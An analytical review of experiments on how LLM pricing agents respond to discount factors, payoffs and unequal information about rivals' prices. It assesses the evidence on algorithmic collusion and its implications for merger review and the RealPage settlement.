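Older models' choices seem to have depended little on the discount factor. Anwar and Georgalos report that Kasberger and colleagues found in 2023 that pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates, which hardly varied with the continuation probability or the reward for cooperating. They attribute a similar finding about GPT-4 to Akata, Schulz and colleagues in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, but that attribution needs some caution because Akata and colleagues describe their games as finitely repeated.

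*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the continuation probability in a repeated game between pairs of models, drawn from a set of six. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, mutual defection earns 1, and cheating on a cooperator earns 3. Average payoffs were 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84 at continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the models cooperated most of the time and the probability made no clear difference. Whether the game repeated at all did matter, since the newer models almost always defected when the prompt described a single game.

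The critical value in this game is (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), or 0.5. All three probabilities exceed it, so the theory doesn't require behavior to change between them. The human evidence gives more reason to expect a change, because people cooperate more as x* falls. Here x*, the confidence in the other player that makes cooperation worthwhile, falls from 43 percent at a continuation probability of 0.7 to 11 percent at 0.9. In another version of the game, players met a new partner each round and could see how that partner had behaved before. Average payoffs in that version fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9. Tewolde and colleagues call this drop counterintuitive, although they ran each pairing only three times.

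In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) avoided the noise of live games by asking each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times and told the models that the game had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent chance of ending after each round. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 kept the same strategy at all four values. GPT-4o's responses varied without a clear trend. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the chance of ending rose, roughly as expected.

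Llama especially seems to have responded to the mention of an ending probability rather than to its size. When the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", Llama often forgave a defection. When the prompt included an ending probability, Llama switched to grim trigger, whether the probability was 1 percent or 50 percent.

Responding to the continuation probability also didn't make the models play better. Neither Gemini nor GPT-5 chose a strategy that was an equilibrium at any of the four values, while Llama's grim trigger was an equilibrium at all of them. With these payoffs the critical value is again 0.5, the lowest probability that Pal and colleagues tested. A model could therefore ignore the probability, always play grim trigger, and still be using an equilibrium strategy. A test of discounting would need values well below 0.5.

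Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested discount factors below the critical value, which was again 0.5. They ran tournaments in which two LLMs faced each other and ten simple programmed strategies.

| Chance that the game continues | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o-mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

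Gemini's cooperation fell slightly while the discount factor was above the critical value and collapsed below it, the closest match to discounting in any of these experiments. GPT-4o-mini cooperated most when the future was shortest. However, each row comes from a single tournament, and the opponents also changed because successful strategies multiplied from phase to phase. GPT-4o-mini died out after two of the five phases at 25 percent, so its 96 percent is based on few games. The gap between 75 and 25 percent is also too wide to show whether Gemini's behaviour changed near 0.5.

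One of Gemini's written explanations suggests looser reasoning. At a continuation probability of 75 percent, it justified a defection partly on the grounds that the 25 percent chance of the game ending favoured the short term. But three more rounds would have followed on average, and players who trusted each other could easily have cooperated. The defection itself may have been sensible, since the opponent had already defected twice.

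### Changing the payoffs or the last round

Pal and colleagues also changed the payoffs, in separate experiments. Mutual cooperation earned 10, mutual defection earned x, and cheating on a cooperator earned 10 + x. The critical value is then

((10 + x) − 10) / ((10 + x) − x) = x/10

so raising x from 0 to 10 moves it from 0 to 1. Most of the models became less cooperative as x rose, and GPT-5 defected almost always at very high values. Claude kept the same forgiving strategy at every x below 10. This shows that payoffs matter to several models, but a test of discounting has to vary the payoffs and the continuation probability together. At a continuation probability of 0.5, for instance, cooperation should be possible when x is 3 and impossible when x is 8. If x is 8, it should become possible again at 0.9.

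An announced last round is a simpler test, because a player who cares only about its own points should defect in that round regardless of what it believes about the other player. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in games with an announced end. In the last of ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

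A player trying to maximise its points might behave as Gemini did if it expected the other player to reciprocate until the end. Claude's pattern is harder to explain that way. The model may have had some other goal, and the sample prompt that Affonso prints doesn't tell the models to maximise anything. Pal and colleagues found even less response when they announced exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, while the other four models cooperated to the end.

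When the prompt doesn't specify a horizon, models tend to act as if the future were long. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89 to 95 percent through round 15 of a game whose length the models didn't know. The revised paper drops its comparison with the prediction for a known last round, which applies only to players who know when the game ends. If models act this way by default, adding a δ of 0.95 to a pricing prompt that already asks for long-run profit may change very little, and most of the effect of patience may come from the instruction that makes the other agent myopic.

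There is least evidence on whether models respond the same way to equivalent wordings of a discount factor. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) compares games that end at random with games fixed at the random games' average length, and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) also compares random with fixed endings. These conditions aren't equivalent, because only a known last round sets off backward induction, so even a model that discounted perfectly could behave differently in the two. A cleaner experiment would give the same model a δ of 0.95, a 5 percent chance of closure and a moving horizon of 20 periods in separate runs. Nobody appears to have published one yet.

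There is some reason to doubt that models would pass. Pal and colleagues' original prompt already made the total number of points the final reward, so a sentence telling the model to maximise its own points would add no information for a player already trying to earn them. When the researchers added that sentence, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always.

### Does the inner process matter?

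Keppo and colleagues argue that the cause of high prices does not matter, and they extend this view to patience. For them, the question is whether the time horizon given in a prompt moves prices in the predicted direction. This is reasonable for some uses. For example, a regulator who finds "maximise immediate profit" in a seller's prompt can expect lower prices without knowing whether the model discounts, provided that the prompt, the model and the market resemble those in the experiment.

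How the agents use δ matters when predicting their prices under a different prompt. Two of the paper's DeepSeek agents charged an average price of 1.80 with a δ of 0.95 and 1.47 with a δ of 0. Linear interpolation between these results gives a price of about 1.64 for a δ of 0.5. But if the agents discount, the monopoly price of 1.92 is still sustainable at 0.5, so there is little reason to expect the average to fall from 1.80. Both forecasts are consistent with the two published values.

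A different model can misapply a discount factor even at values already tested. Two GPT-5-mini agents with a δ of 0 set an average price of 1.046, just above their cost of 1. By the demand formula, either could have more than tripled its immediate profit by raising its price to about 1.33. Their prices moved in the expected direction, but the agents were not maximising immediate profit. They behaved more as if short-term thinking meant low prices.

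The largest extrapolation is from discount factors in prompts to the discount rates of companies. Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a deal makes firms' pricing objectives more alike, including the discount rates they apply to capital. Two firms that discount at 8 and 12 percent a year and reprice every day have discount factors per period of 0.9998 and 0.9997. In theory, both are far above any critical value in the logit duopoly, and an experiment that compares 0.95 with 0 gives no reason to think that such a small difference would affect the firms' prices.

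## A patient agent against a myopic one

Keppo and colleagues tested unequal patience with pairs of agents running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The prompt set the discount factor at 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic ones. They paired two patient agents, two myopic agents, and one of each, and ran each pairing ten times. Every agent saw its rival's past prices, and a run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

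| Pair | Average price (standard deviation across runs) | Price elevation | Approximate Δ | Average rounds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 (0.03) | 22% | 0.91 | 195 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 (0.02) | 10% | 0.49 | 141 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 (0.01) | about 0% | 0.00 | 159 |

The values in the Δ column are this report's own approximations. They assume both firms charge the average price, and they use the exact benchmark profits in *Market Signal Injection* (2026). The other profit and best-reply figures below are also this report's own calculations, based on the demand formula.

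Keppo and colleagues describe a run in which two patient agents opened at 5.00 and 1.80. The agents tried different prices for about 75 rounds, then settled within half a cent of each other, at 1.793 and 1.796. The mixed pair they describe settled by about round 25, with the patient agent at 1.653 and the myopic agent at 1.602. That run ended at round 103, so its stable phase lasted only 78 rounds.

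### A correct direction and one wrong level

Prices fell from 1.80 to 1.62 when a myopic agent replaced one of the patient agents, as the theory predicts. The drop is far too large to be due to chance, even with only ten runs per condition.

The mixed pair also charged 15 cents more than the Nash price of 1.47, a gap about 18 times its standard error. This contradicts the threshold model in the same paper, which rules out collusion with a myopic firm and so implies the Nash price. Keppo and colleagues are right that the results align "directionally" with their proposition, but the price was higher than the proposition implies.

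They also conclude that diversity in time horizons itself disrupts coordination. The experiment can't establish this, because the mixed pair was also less patient on average than the uniformly patient pair. The mixed pair's price was only 2 cents below 1.64, the midpoint between the prices of the two uniform pairs. If unequal patience itself did much to disrupt coordination, the mixed price should have been well below that midpoint.

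A better baseline for the mixed pair would be two agents that both have a δ of 0.475, which would keep the average discount factor constant. In theory, those two agents could still sustain the full monopoly price. But the published results cover only discount factors of 0 and 0.95, so they can't be used to test the prediction that moderate impatience hardly matters.

The theory's prediction was most accurate for the two myopic agents. When both agents have a δ of 0, the theory allows only one price, 1.473. The agents averaged 1.472, although they never saw the demand formula.

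That result is better evidence of the model's competence than the one-shot test that Keppo and colleagues ran beforehand. They gave the model the demand formula with different parameters and counted a price as correct if it was within 5 percent of the optimum. In the duopoly, 46 of 50 answers passed for one seller and 42 of 50 for the other. But with those parameters the cost is 3.00, the Nash price is about 3.12 and the monopoly price is about 3.15. The cost and the monopoly price are both within 5 percent of the Nash price, so an agent could have passed by charging either one.

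### Was the patient agent leading?

The leader price, a firm's best price against a rival that best-responds, is 1.638 in this market. The patient agent in the mixed run charged 1.653, close to that price, so it may have been leading while the myopic agent followed to maximize its immediate profit. If so, the mixed market would be a case of price leadership rather than a weaker version of the collusion between two patient agents.

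There is a theoretical reason to expect the patient agent to lead. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies one long-run player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all previous play. If the opponents assign any positive probability to the long-run player always choosing the action it would most like to commit to, then its payoff in any Nash equilibrium has a lower bound, which approaches the leader's payoff as its discount factor approaches 1. Manea notes in *Reputation*, a set of lecture notes, that a single very impatient opponent can replace the series.

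Intuitively, a patient player can keep choosing the same action until its opponents come to expect it. In the logit market, a patient firm that charges 1.64 while its rival is still at 1.47 earns 0.022 less per round than the Nash profit. Once the rival responds, the patient firm earns 0.014 more. With a δ of 0.95, the early losses are worth bearing if the rival takes at most nine rounds to respond. Keppo and colleagues never told the myopic agent its rival's discount factor, so it could have had the kind of doubt that the theorem requires.

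The myopic agent's price fits less well, because the best reply to 1.653 is 1.55 and the agent charged 1.60. This mistake reduced its profit by less than 1 percent, so an agent learning by trial and error might never notice it. The patient agent gained more, earning 0.264 per round compared with 0.237 in the exact leader outcome.

The stopping rule shows that this wasn't a quirk of one run. It required the two prices to differ by no more than 5 percent, so if they averaged 1.62, the lower one was at least 1.58. At that limit, the higher price is 1.66, and the best reply to it is 1.55. In the exact leader outcome, the prices are 1.638 and 1.545, which differ by 6 percent. A pair that settled there would have continued to round 1,000, whereas the mixed runs ended after 141 rounds on average.

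The myopic agent may have been simply undercutting its opponent rather than best-responding. In round 4 it wrote that if its opponent raised the price, it would consider "setting a price slightly below the opponent's". Against a rival that always stays 5 cents below, the most profitable price for a patient firm is about 1.94, because each increase raises the rival's price by the same amount. A patient agent that stopped at 1.65 against such a rival would have priced 29 cents too low, and would be close to the leader price only by coincidence.

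The published prices put the myopic agent between best-responding and matching its rival. It charged 1.47 against another myopic agent. When it faced a patient agent that charged 18 cents more than that, its own price was 13 cents higher. Best-responding would have added 8 cents, and matching would have added 18. The comparison is rough because it compares one run with an average of ten, and because each agent's price also influences the other's.

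The midpoint between a patient agent's usual price (1.80) and a myopic agent's (1.47) is 1.64, almost exactly the leader price, so a simple compromise would also look much like leadership. The match is suggestive, but it would be much more convincing in a market where the midpoint and the leader price were far apart.

Keppo and colleagues give another explanation, based on their reading of the agents' written reasoning. They say the myopic agent can't credibly commit to future punishment, so the patient agent has less reason to cooperate. This doesn't fit their own model, where firms punish by returning to the Nash price, which needs no commitment. In the model, the myopic firm's own temptation to undercut prevents collusion.

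### How to tell leadership from collusion

The simplest test would replace the patient agent with a program that always charges 1.65 and so can't retaliate. If the myopic agent still settles at 1.60, the threat of retaliation did not affect its price. If its price drops to 1.55 once it has had time to learn that the program doesn't respond to price cuts, the threat was probably keeping its price higher before.

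Repeating the test with the rival's price fixed at 1.80 would show whether the agent is best-responding, which gives 1.61, or staying 5 cents below the rival, which gives 1.75. This would be easy to run, as *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) already screens models for competence using a similar set-up. In that screen, a lone agent faces a rival fixed at the monopoly price and should discover that its best reply is 1.66. Nobody seems to have done the same with an agent told to be myopic.

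An experimenter could also force the myopic agent to cut its price for a few rounds. If the agents are colluding, the patient agent should retaliate. A patient agent that is merely leading has no reason to retaliate, because continuing to charge 1.65 is the best way to bring its rival's price back up.

It is also unclear why the patient agent didn't cut its price. When its rival charged 1.60, the patient agent could have raised its profit by 6 percent for one round by cutting its price to 1.53. Perhaps it expected its rival to cut its price too, or perhaps it never discovered that the cut would be profitable. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, propose a general test for such cases, which checks whether an agent could earn substantially more in the long run by switching to another policy while its rivals keep responding as they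 do now. They don't claim that the price patterns in their own experiments would pass this test.

One of those patterns looks much like leadership. Bichler and colleagues paired two LLM agents in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. The agents differed in how they received the market history and how they set prices, but both could see their rival's prices. Over the last 100 periods, one agent always charged the highest price allowed. The other matched it two thirds of the time and charged one step less in the remaining third, when it won the whole market. It therefore took 66 percent of the profit. The first agent never responded to the undercutting, and the pair still earned 98 percent of the monopoly profit. This was a single run, but it shows that one agent can keep its price high while the other undercuts it and earns more, even when the experimenters haven't made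 either agent myopic.

High prices without threats are also possible in theory. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a seller whose pricing program learns from experience and a rival that optimises its own revenue against that program. Prices end up near the monopoly level even if the rival chooses a policy that doesn't depend on the learner's prices and so can't contain a threat.

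### GPT-5-mini and the difference between price and profit

Keppo and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. The order of the prices was the same, but the levels were much more extreme.

| Pair of GPT-5-mini agents | Average price | Price elevation | Approximate profit per firm | Approximate Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.31 | 57% | 0.239 | 0.14 |
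| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | 36% | 0.333 | 0.96 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.05 | −29% | 0.023 | −1.75 |

The two patient agents were the most collusive pair by price, but the mixed pair was by far the most collusive by profit. The patient agents had priced above the monopoly level, and replacing one of them with a myopic agent brought the price back to roughly that level. The mixed pair's Δ of 0.96 is even higher than the 0.91 of two patient DeepSeek agents.

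These profits are approximate because Keppo and colleagues report only average prices for GPT-5-mini, but the stopping rule limits the error. If the two prices were a full 5 percent apart, Δ would be about 0.16 for the patient pair and still about 0.96 for the mixed pair, so the ranking would not change.

Buyers were better off in the mixed market too. Under logit demand, consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, is μ × ln(1 + x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is e^((2 − p₁)/μ) and x₂ is the same expression with p₂. It rose from 0.11 at a price of 2.31 to 0.28 at 2.00, compared with 0.72 at the Nash price. Replacing a patient agent with a myopic one therefore helped both sellers and buyers, so it's hard to call the fall in price a breakdown of collusion.

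The leader price can't explain the mixed result here, because it depends only on demand and cost and so is 1.638 whichever model sets the prices. GPT-5-mini's average price was 36 cents higher. If both agents charged 2.00, the myopic agent could have raised its immediate profit by 31 percent by cutting its price to 1.69, so it clearly wasn't maximising immediate profit.

The word "myopic" in the prompt may lead GPT-5-mini to price just below its rival, which would explain the prices in both of its markets that contained a myopic agent. Two myopic agents would keep undercutting each other until they were close to cost, and they ended at 1.05. A single myopic agent would stay just below a patient rival, however high that rival went, so the patient agent would do best at around 1.94, close to the observed average of 2.00. This is a conjecture, but it fits much better than ordinary best-responding,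 since a myopic agent's best reply rises only from 1.33 to 1.69 as its rival's price goes from 1.05 to 2.00. The conjecture fails for DeepSeek, because its two myopic agents stopped at 1.47 instead of undercutting each other further.

High prices from a short-sighted agent have misled researchers before. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning programs with a δ near 0 settled on high prices if their initial profit estimates were far too high. The programs had failed to learn that undercutting would be profitable, and when the researchers forced one of them to cut its price, its rival didn't punish it. Forcing a price cut in GPT-5-mini's mixed pair would show whether anything other than poor optimisation held the price at 2.00.

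### Should merger reviews look at time horizons?

In their 2023 draft merger guidelines, the US agencies suggested that algorithms could help firms coordinate by making markets more transparent and speeding up rivals' responses to price cuts, according to Charles River Associates' *Algorithms, AI, and coordinated effects under the draft 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2023). Keppo and colleagues propose that authorities reviewing a merger also consider whether it would make firms' pricing objectives more alike.

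The agents' prices partly support this. Replacing a mixed pair with two patient agents raised the average price by 11 percent with DeepSeek and 16 percent with GPT-5-mini. But two myopic agents are equally alike, and they charged the lowest prices in both experiments. The increase therefore came from making the myopic agent patient rather than from making the pair alike. A merger that left every remaining firm pursuing immediate profit would also make their objectives more alike, but on this evidence it would lower prices.

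The experiments also tested unequal patience only in duopolies, but the proposal matters only in markets that start with at least three firms, because a merger between the only two sellers creates a monopoly.

Gal and Rubinfeld (2023) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that differences between firms should carry less weight in merger analysis where algorithms are involved. The GPT-5-mini result supports their caution. An authority that relied on the sellers' different time horizons to prevent collusion would have approved a market in which they earned nearly the full monopoly profit.

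Even where a difference in horizons keeps prices down, the difference may not last, because a firm can change its agent's horizon by editing a line in a prompt. Keppo and colleagues leave open whether firms would choose to make their agents alike, but the prices they report allow a rough answer.

| A firm's own agent | Rival's agent | Firm's profit with DeepSeek | Firm's profit with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
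| Patient | Patient | 0.327 | 0.239 |
| Myopic | Patient | 0.298 | 0.28 to 0.38 |
| Patient | Myopic | 0.264 | 0.28 to 0.38 |
| Myopic | Myopic | 0.223 | 0.023 |

The DeepSeek figures for unequal pairs come from the single run described above, and the GPT-5-mini ranges cover every division of prices that the stopping rule allows. With DeepSeek, a firm earns more with a patient agent whatever its rival does. Both firms would therefore choose patient agents, and the price would rise to 1.80 without any merger. With GPT-5-mini, a firm earns more by choosing the opposite type of agent from its rival's. One firm would therefore use a patient agent and the other a myopic one, the average price would be 2.00, and neither firm would gain by changing its prompt.

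## Agents with unequal information

To test unequal information, Keppo and colleagues kept both agents patient, with a discount factor of 0.95. Both agents saw their own past prices, sales and profits, but only one, the informed agent, also saw its rival's past prices.

| Model | Agents that see the rival's prices | Runs | Average price | Price elevation | Approximate Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
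| DeepSeek | Both | 10 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek | One | 10 | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5-mini | Both | 5 | 2.31 | 57% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | One | 5 | 2.09 | 42% | 0.83 |

The Δ values and the other profit and sales figures for these agents are original calculations from the demand formula. The Δ values are calculated as if both firms charged the average price.

With DeepSeek, prices moved in the direction the theory predicts. Hiding one agent's view of its rival lowered the price to 1.58, more than making one agent myopic did (1.62). The result had a standard deviation across runs of less than a cent.

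The price level is harder to explain. If an agent that sees no rival prices never detects an undercut, the two-price model rules out collusion and implies the Nash price of 1.47. The observed average was 10 cents higher, a gap more than 40 times its standard error. If the agent detects even a few undercuts, the model allows too high a price, because at a discount factor of 0.95 a 3.4 percent chance of detection is enough to sustain the monopoly price. For poor monitoring to cap the price at 1.58, the uninformed agent would have to detect only about one undercut in 230.

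### Undetected cheating, or no price to follow?

Demand in this market contains no noise, so an agent would have to be unusually inattentive to keep missing its rival's undercutting. Keppo and colleagues describe a run in which the uninformed agent charged 1.60 throughout. The informed agent tried 1.65 in round 7, began testing 1.55 in round 41, and eventually settled there. An agent charging 1.60 sells to 49 percent of customers when its rival charges 1.65 and to 41 percent when its rival charges 1.55. That drop was enough to reveal the undercutting, but the uninformed agent did not change its price.

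The run doesn't look much like undetected cheating. In the monitoring model, one firm secretly undercuts a collusive price that both firms are already charging. These two agents never reached a collusive price near 1.80. The uninformed agent never charged more than 1.70, and the informed agent did so in less than 1 percent of rounds. Collusion failed to start, and the theory explains much less about that than about why established collusion breaks down.

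The uninformed agent may have been unable to work out its rival's price from its own sales. It would then have missed its rival's increase to 1.65 in round 7, which looked like an invitation to raise prices together. A simpler possibility is that these agents usually reach high prices by moving towards the price they see their rival charge. An agent that couldn't see its rival's price would then stay near its first guess, whether or not it could detect cheating.

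The informed agent's behavior makes sense under either explanation. Against a rival that always charges 1.60, the most profitable price is 1.53, and 1.55 earns within 0.2 percent of the maximum. A rival that never reacts can't punish a price cut, so a patient firm should set the same price as a myopic one. The prices of 1.60 and 1.55 are close to the leader outcome of 1.64 and 1.55. The uninformed agent seems to have become the leader by accident, because it didn't react. If so, the price stayed above 1.47 without any threat of retaliation, and this was not tacit collusion.

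An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing what the uninformed agent receives. An alert whenever the rival cuts its price, but not the price itself, would restore monitoring without giving the agent a price to copy. A tool that calculates the rival's price from the agent's own sales would do the inference for the agent. Prices from an unrelated market would give the agent something to copy but no way to monitor its rival. If those prices brought the average back to 1.80, monitoring probably had little to do with the original fall.

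### When hiding a price raises prices

GPT-5-mini's results also fit the theory only superficially. Hiding the rival's price from one agent lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.09, which is still 8 percent above the monopoly price. When both agents were informed, they had priced so far above the monopoly level that this reduction raised the average profit per firm from 0.239 to 0.318. It also doubled consumer surplus, from 0.11 to 0.22. In the monitoring model, however, poorer information can only reduce colluding firms' profits.

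A second GPT-5-mini experiment also contradicts the predicted direction. Keppo and colleagues repeated each condition with an added instruction to avoid tacit collusion. With that instruction, two patient agents that could see each other's prices charged 1.04 on average, barely above cost. When one of them couldn't see its rival's prices, the average rose to 1.44, close to the Nash price.

Hiding prices thus lowered a very high average and raised a very low one. We would expect this if GPT-5-mini agents follow the prices they see, upwards when the prompt asks only for profit and downwards when it also warns against collusion, because an agent can't follow prices that it can't see. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Each average comes from only five runs, but the differences are far too large to be sampling noise.

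### The missing pair

Keppo and colleagues conclude that unequal data access disrupts collusion, but they never paired two uninformed agents, so they can't separate the effect of inequality from the effect of missing information. The patience experiment did include the comparable case, a pair of myopic agents.

Two uninformed agents might also settle near 1.58, in which case the inequality would have had no additional effect. They might instead return to 1.80, which would be strong evidence that the inequality itself matters. They might even go higher, since Wu and Zeevi showed that sellers who ignore their rivals' prices can misjudge demand and drift towards the monopoly price.

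In October 2026, Bichler and colleagues ran something close to the missing comparison with another model, Gemini 3 Flash. They were studying how an LLM's "deployment" affects its prices. Their term covers the whole interface between the model and the market, including how the model receives the market history, how often it decides and what form its answer takes.

Their P-R-1 deployment follows the design of Fish and colleagues. The code stands for point price, raw (period-by-period) history and one period between decisions. In the D-S deployments, the model receives a summary with one row for each price it has charged, with figures such as its average sales and profit at that price. It returns a probability distribution over 21 possible prices, and a program draws prices from that distribution until the model's next decision 1, 25 or 50 periods later (D-S-1, D-S-25 and D-S-50). In P-S-1,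 the model receives the summary and sets a single price every period.

Bichler and colleagues started with two P-R-1 agents in the standard logit duopoly, changed one or more parts of the deployment, and ran each version five times. Like Lee, they report a price index on which 0 is the one-shot Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. For versions restricted to 21 prices, they use the nearest equivalents to these two prices on that grid.

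| Change from the P-R-1 control | Price index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1.91 |
| Answer is a probability distribution | 1.07 | 1.94 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 | 1.73 |
| History summarised | 0.53 | 1.71 |
| Rival's price hidden and history summarised | 0.31 | 1.61 |
| Both, with a probability distribution | 0.24 | 1.59 |
| Both, with a distribution every 50 periods | 0.14 | 1.53 |

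Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved price elevation, and doing both lowered it further. Changing the form of the answer had a much smaller effect. With 100 potential customers, hiding the rival's price raised consumer surplus from 33.7 to 49.6 per period, compared with 71.5 at the Nash price.

The hidden-price runs varied widely, however, from about 0.25 to 0.93 on the index, and the highest fell within the control group's range of 0.92 to 1.01. Bichler and colleagues therefore don't count hiding the price alone as a robust effect, whereas summarising the history lowered prices in all five runs. They appear to have hidden prices from both agents. If so, one pair stayed close to the monopoly price without either agent seeing what the other charged. The theory allows this because sales reveal enough for the agents to monitor each other, but they may also have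 reached that price without any monitoring.

Hiding prices from one DeepSeek agent lowered the same index from 0.73 to 0.23, a larger drop than hiding them from both Gemini agents caused. If missing information alone weakened collusion, the drop should have been at least as large with two uninformed agents as with one. This is only a hint that inequality itself matters, because the models and prompts differ too much to support a firmer conclusion.

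### Which information the agents use

The summaries mainly removed the order of events, since they still included the rival's average price whenever that price was visible. Without that order, an agent can't easily tell whether its rival followed a price increase or undercut it, so it's hard to reward one and punish the other.

Shortening the history had no such effect. Agents that chose from the 21 prices scored 1.09 with a raw history of 100 periods and 1.13 with five. This result fits the theory and simple imitation equally well, because grim trigger, tit-for-tat and matching a rival's last price all need only the previous period's prices.

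The high-price agents also experimented less. Bichler and colleagues found that agents in the control group repeated the same price in 92 percent of their last fifty decisions, compared with 55 percent for agents with hidden prices and summarised histories. An agent that never changes its price can't find out whether undercutting would raise its profit, so agents may have stayed at 1.91 partly because they had mostly stopped trying other prices.

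Information about a rival can also have the opposite effect. Bichler and colleagues paired a P-R-1 agent with conventional learning programs in the logit market, including regret matching, which shifts towards prices that would have earned more in the past. The fully informed version of regret matching uses the rival's visible price and the demand formula to calculate what every alternative price would have earned, while the less informed version learns only from its own profits. The P-R-1 agent's price index was 0.57 against the less informed version and 0.04 against the fully informed one.

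These averages come from only two and five runs, but the gap makes economic sense. A firm can use its rival's price to check that the rival is still cooperating, which supports collusion, or to undercut the rival as profitably as possible, which destroys collusion. Keppo and colleagues' model includes only the first use, while Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory includes both.

### Mixed information in a winner-takes-all market

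Bichler and colleagues also paired agents with different deployments in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Each unit costs 0.10 to make, and buyers will pay up to 0.36, which is the monopoly price. Because prices move in small steps, two firms have one-shot equilibria at 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126. One agent always used P-R-1 and saw its rival's prices, while the other received summaries, with or without those prices. The table gives results for the last 100 periods of single 300-period runs.

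| Agent receiving summaries | Can it see the rival's price? | Average market price | Its share of the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-S-1 | Yes | 0.36 | 66% |
| D-S-1 | No | 0.26 | 71% |
| P-S-1 | Yes | 0.28 | 86% |
| P-S-1 | No | 0.25 | 25% |

Hiding the rival's price from D-S-1 lowered the market price from 0.36 to 0.26, still about twice the highest competitive price. In the run with visible prices, described earlier, D-S-1 sometimes undercut a rival that stayed at the top price. When it could not see that price, D-S-1 learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, and raised its price to follow its rival's. P-R-1 periodically undercut D-S-1 to win back customers, then returned to a high price.

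Poor monitoring is unlikely to explain the lower price. When two firms charge the same price in this market, each sells to half of the customers. If one undercuts, the other sells nothing, so it knows immediately. A firm can therefore use grim trigger without seeing its rival's price, and the theory predicts that two patient firms could collude just as well without that information. Hiding the rival's price did prevent D-S-1 from setting its own price precisely under it.

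The better-informed firm also didn't earn more in every run. Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek run fits their model's prediction, as the informed agent undercut its rival and earned 53 percent of the profit. In the D-S-1 run, the less informed agent usually charged the lower price and earned 71 percent. In the P-S-1 run, where prices were hidden, the informed agent again had the advantage. With one run per condition, some of these reversals could be due to chance.

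### Patient, informed and still competitive

Some conventional programs had everything that the theory requires and still didn't collude. Bichler and colleagues put seven learning programs into the winner-takes-all market in all 28 pairings, including each program against itself. They ran each pairing ten times for 10 million periods. In 25 of the 28 markets, the average final price was in the competitive range.

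The most relevant program is PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts its behaviour to increase its accumulated reward, which here is long-run profit. Two PPO programs ended up competing in these experiments, even though each had access to its rival's price. This shows that patience and good information predict little on their own. The result is consistent with the folk theorem, which allows both competition and collusion.

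Two programs that learned only from their own profits ended at an average price of 0.343, close to the monopoly level. They used a method called UCB, which favours prices that have either earned well or been tried few times. They didn't use each other's prices, so better monitoring can't explain their high prices. Comparing only the UCB and PPO pairs wouldn't show that ignoring rivals makes collusion possible, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

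### Markets with noise

Keppo et al. and Bichler et al. both used markets in which the same prices always produce the same sales and every seller has the same constant cost. Neither group gave its agents private costs or private signals about demand, so their results can't be used to test the theory's predictions about price wars after false alarms or about how hidden costs make prices rigid.

Fish and colleagues come closer to testing the hard case for collusion, in which sales are noisy and rivals' prices are hidden. According to Keppo and colleagues, Fish and colleagues also tried random demand and still found supracompetitive prices. But agents in their standard design see each other's prices, so an agent with poor sales can check whether its rival has cut its price.

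Adding noise to the DeepSeek experiment would also help explain the original result. Noise should lower prices further if the uninformed agent had been using its sales to track its rival, but moderate noise should make little difference if the agent had been ignoring that evidence.

### What this means for the RealPage case

Keppo and colleagues apply their findings to RealPage, whose software gives landlords daily rent recommendations. Landlords don't have to follow them, but critics argue that the software's access to confidential data helps landlords charge as much as possible (Fortune, 2025). The US government sued the company under antitrust law on the theory that shared data helps competitors coordinate, and Keppo and colleagues describe their experiment as direct evidence for that theory.

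The federal case ended in a settlement, which the court approved in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The US Department of Justice (2025) said that, with limited exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competing properties' nonpublic data when it recommends rents. It may train its models only on data that are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. ProPublica reports that the company must also stop collecting nonpublic data through market surveys, and remove or redesign features that restrict rent cuts or align competitors' prices.

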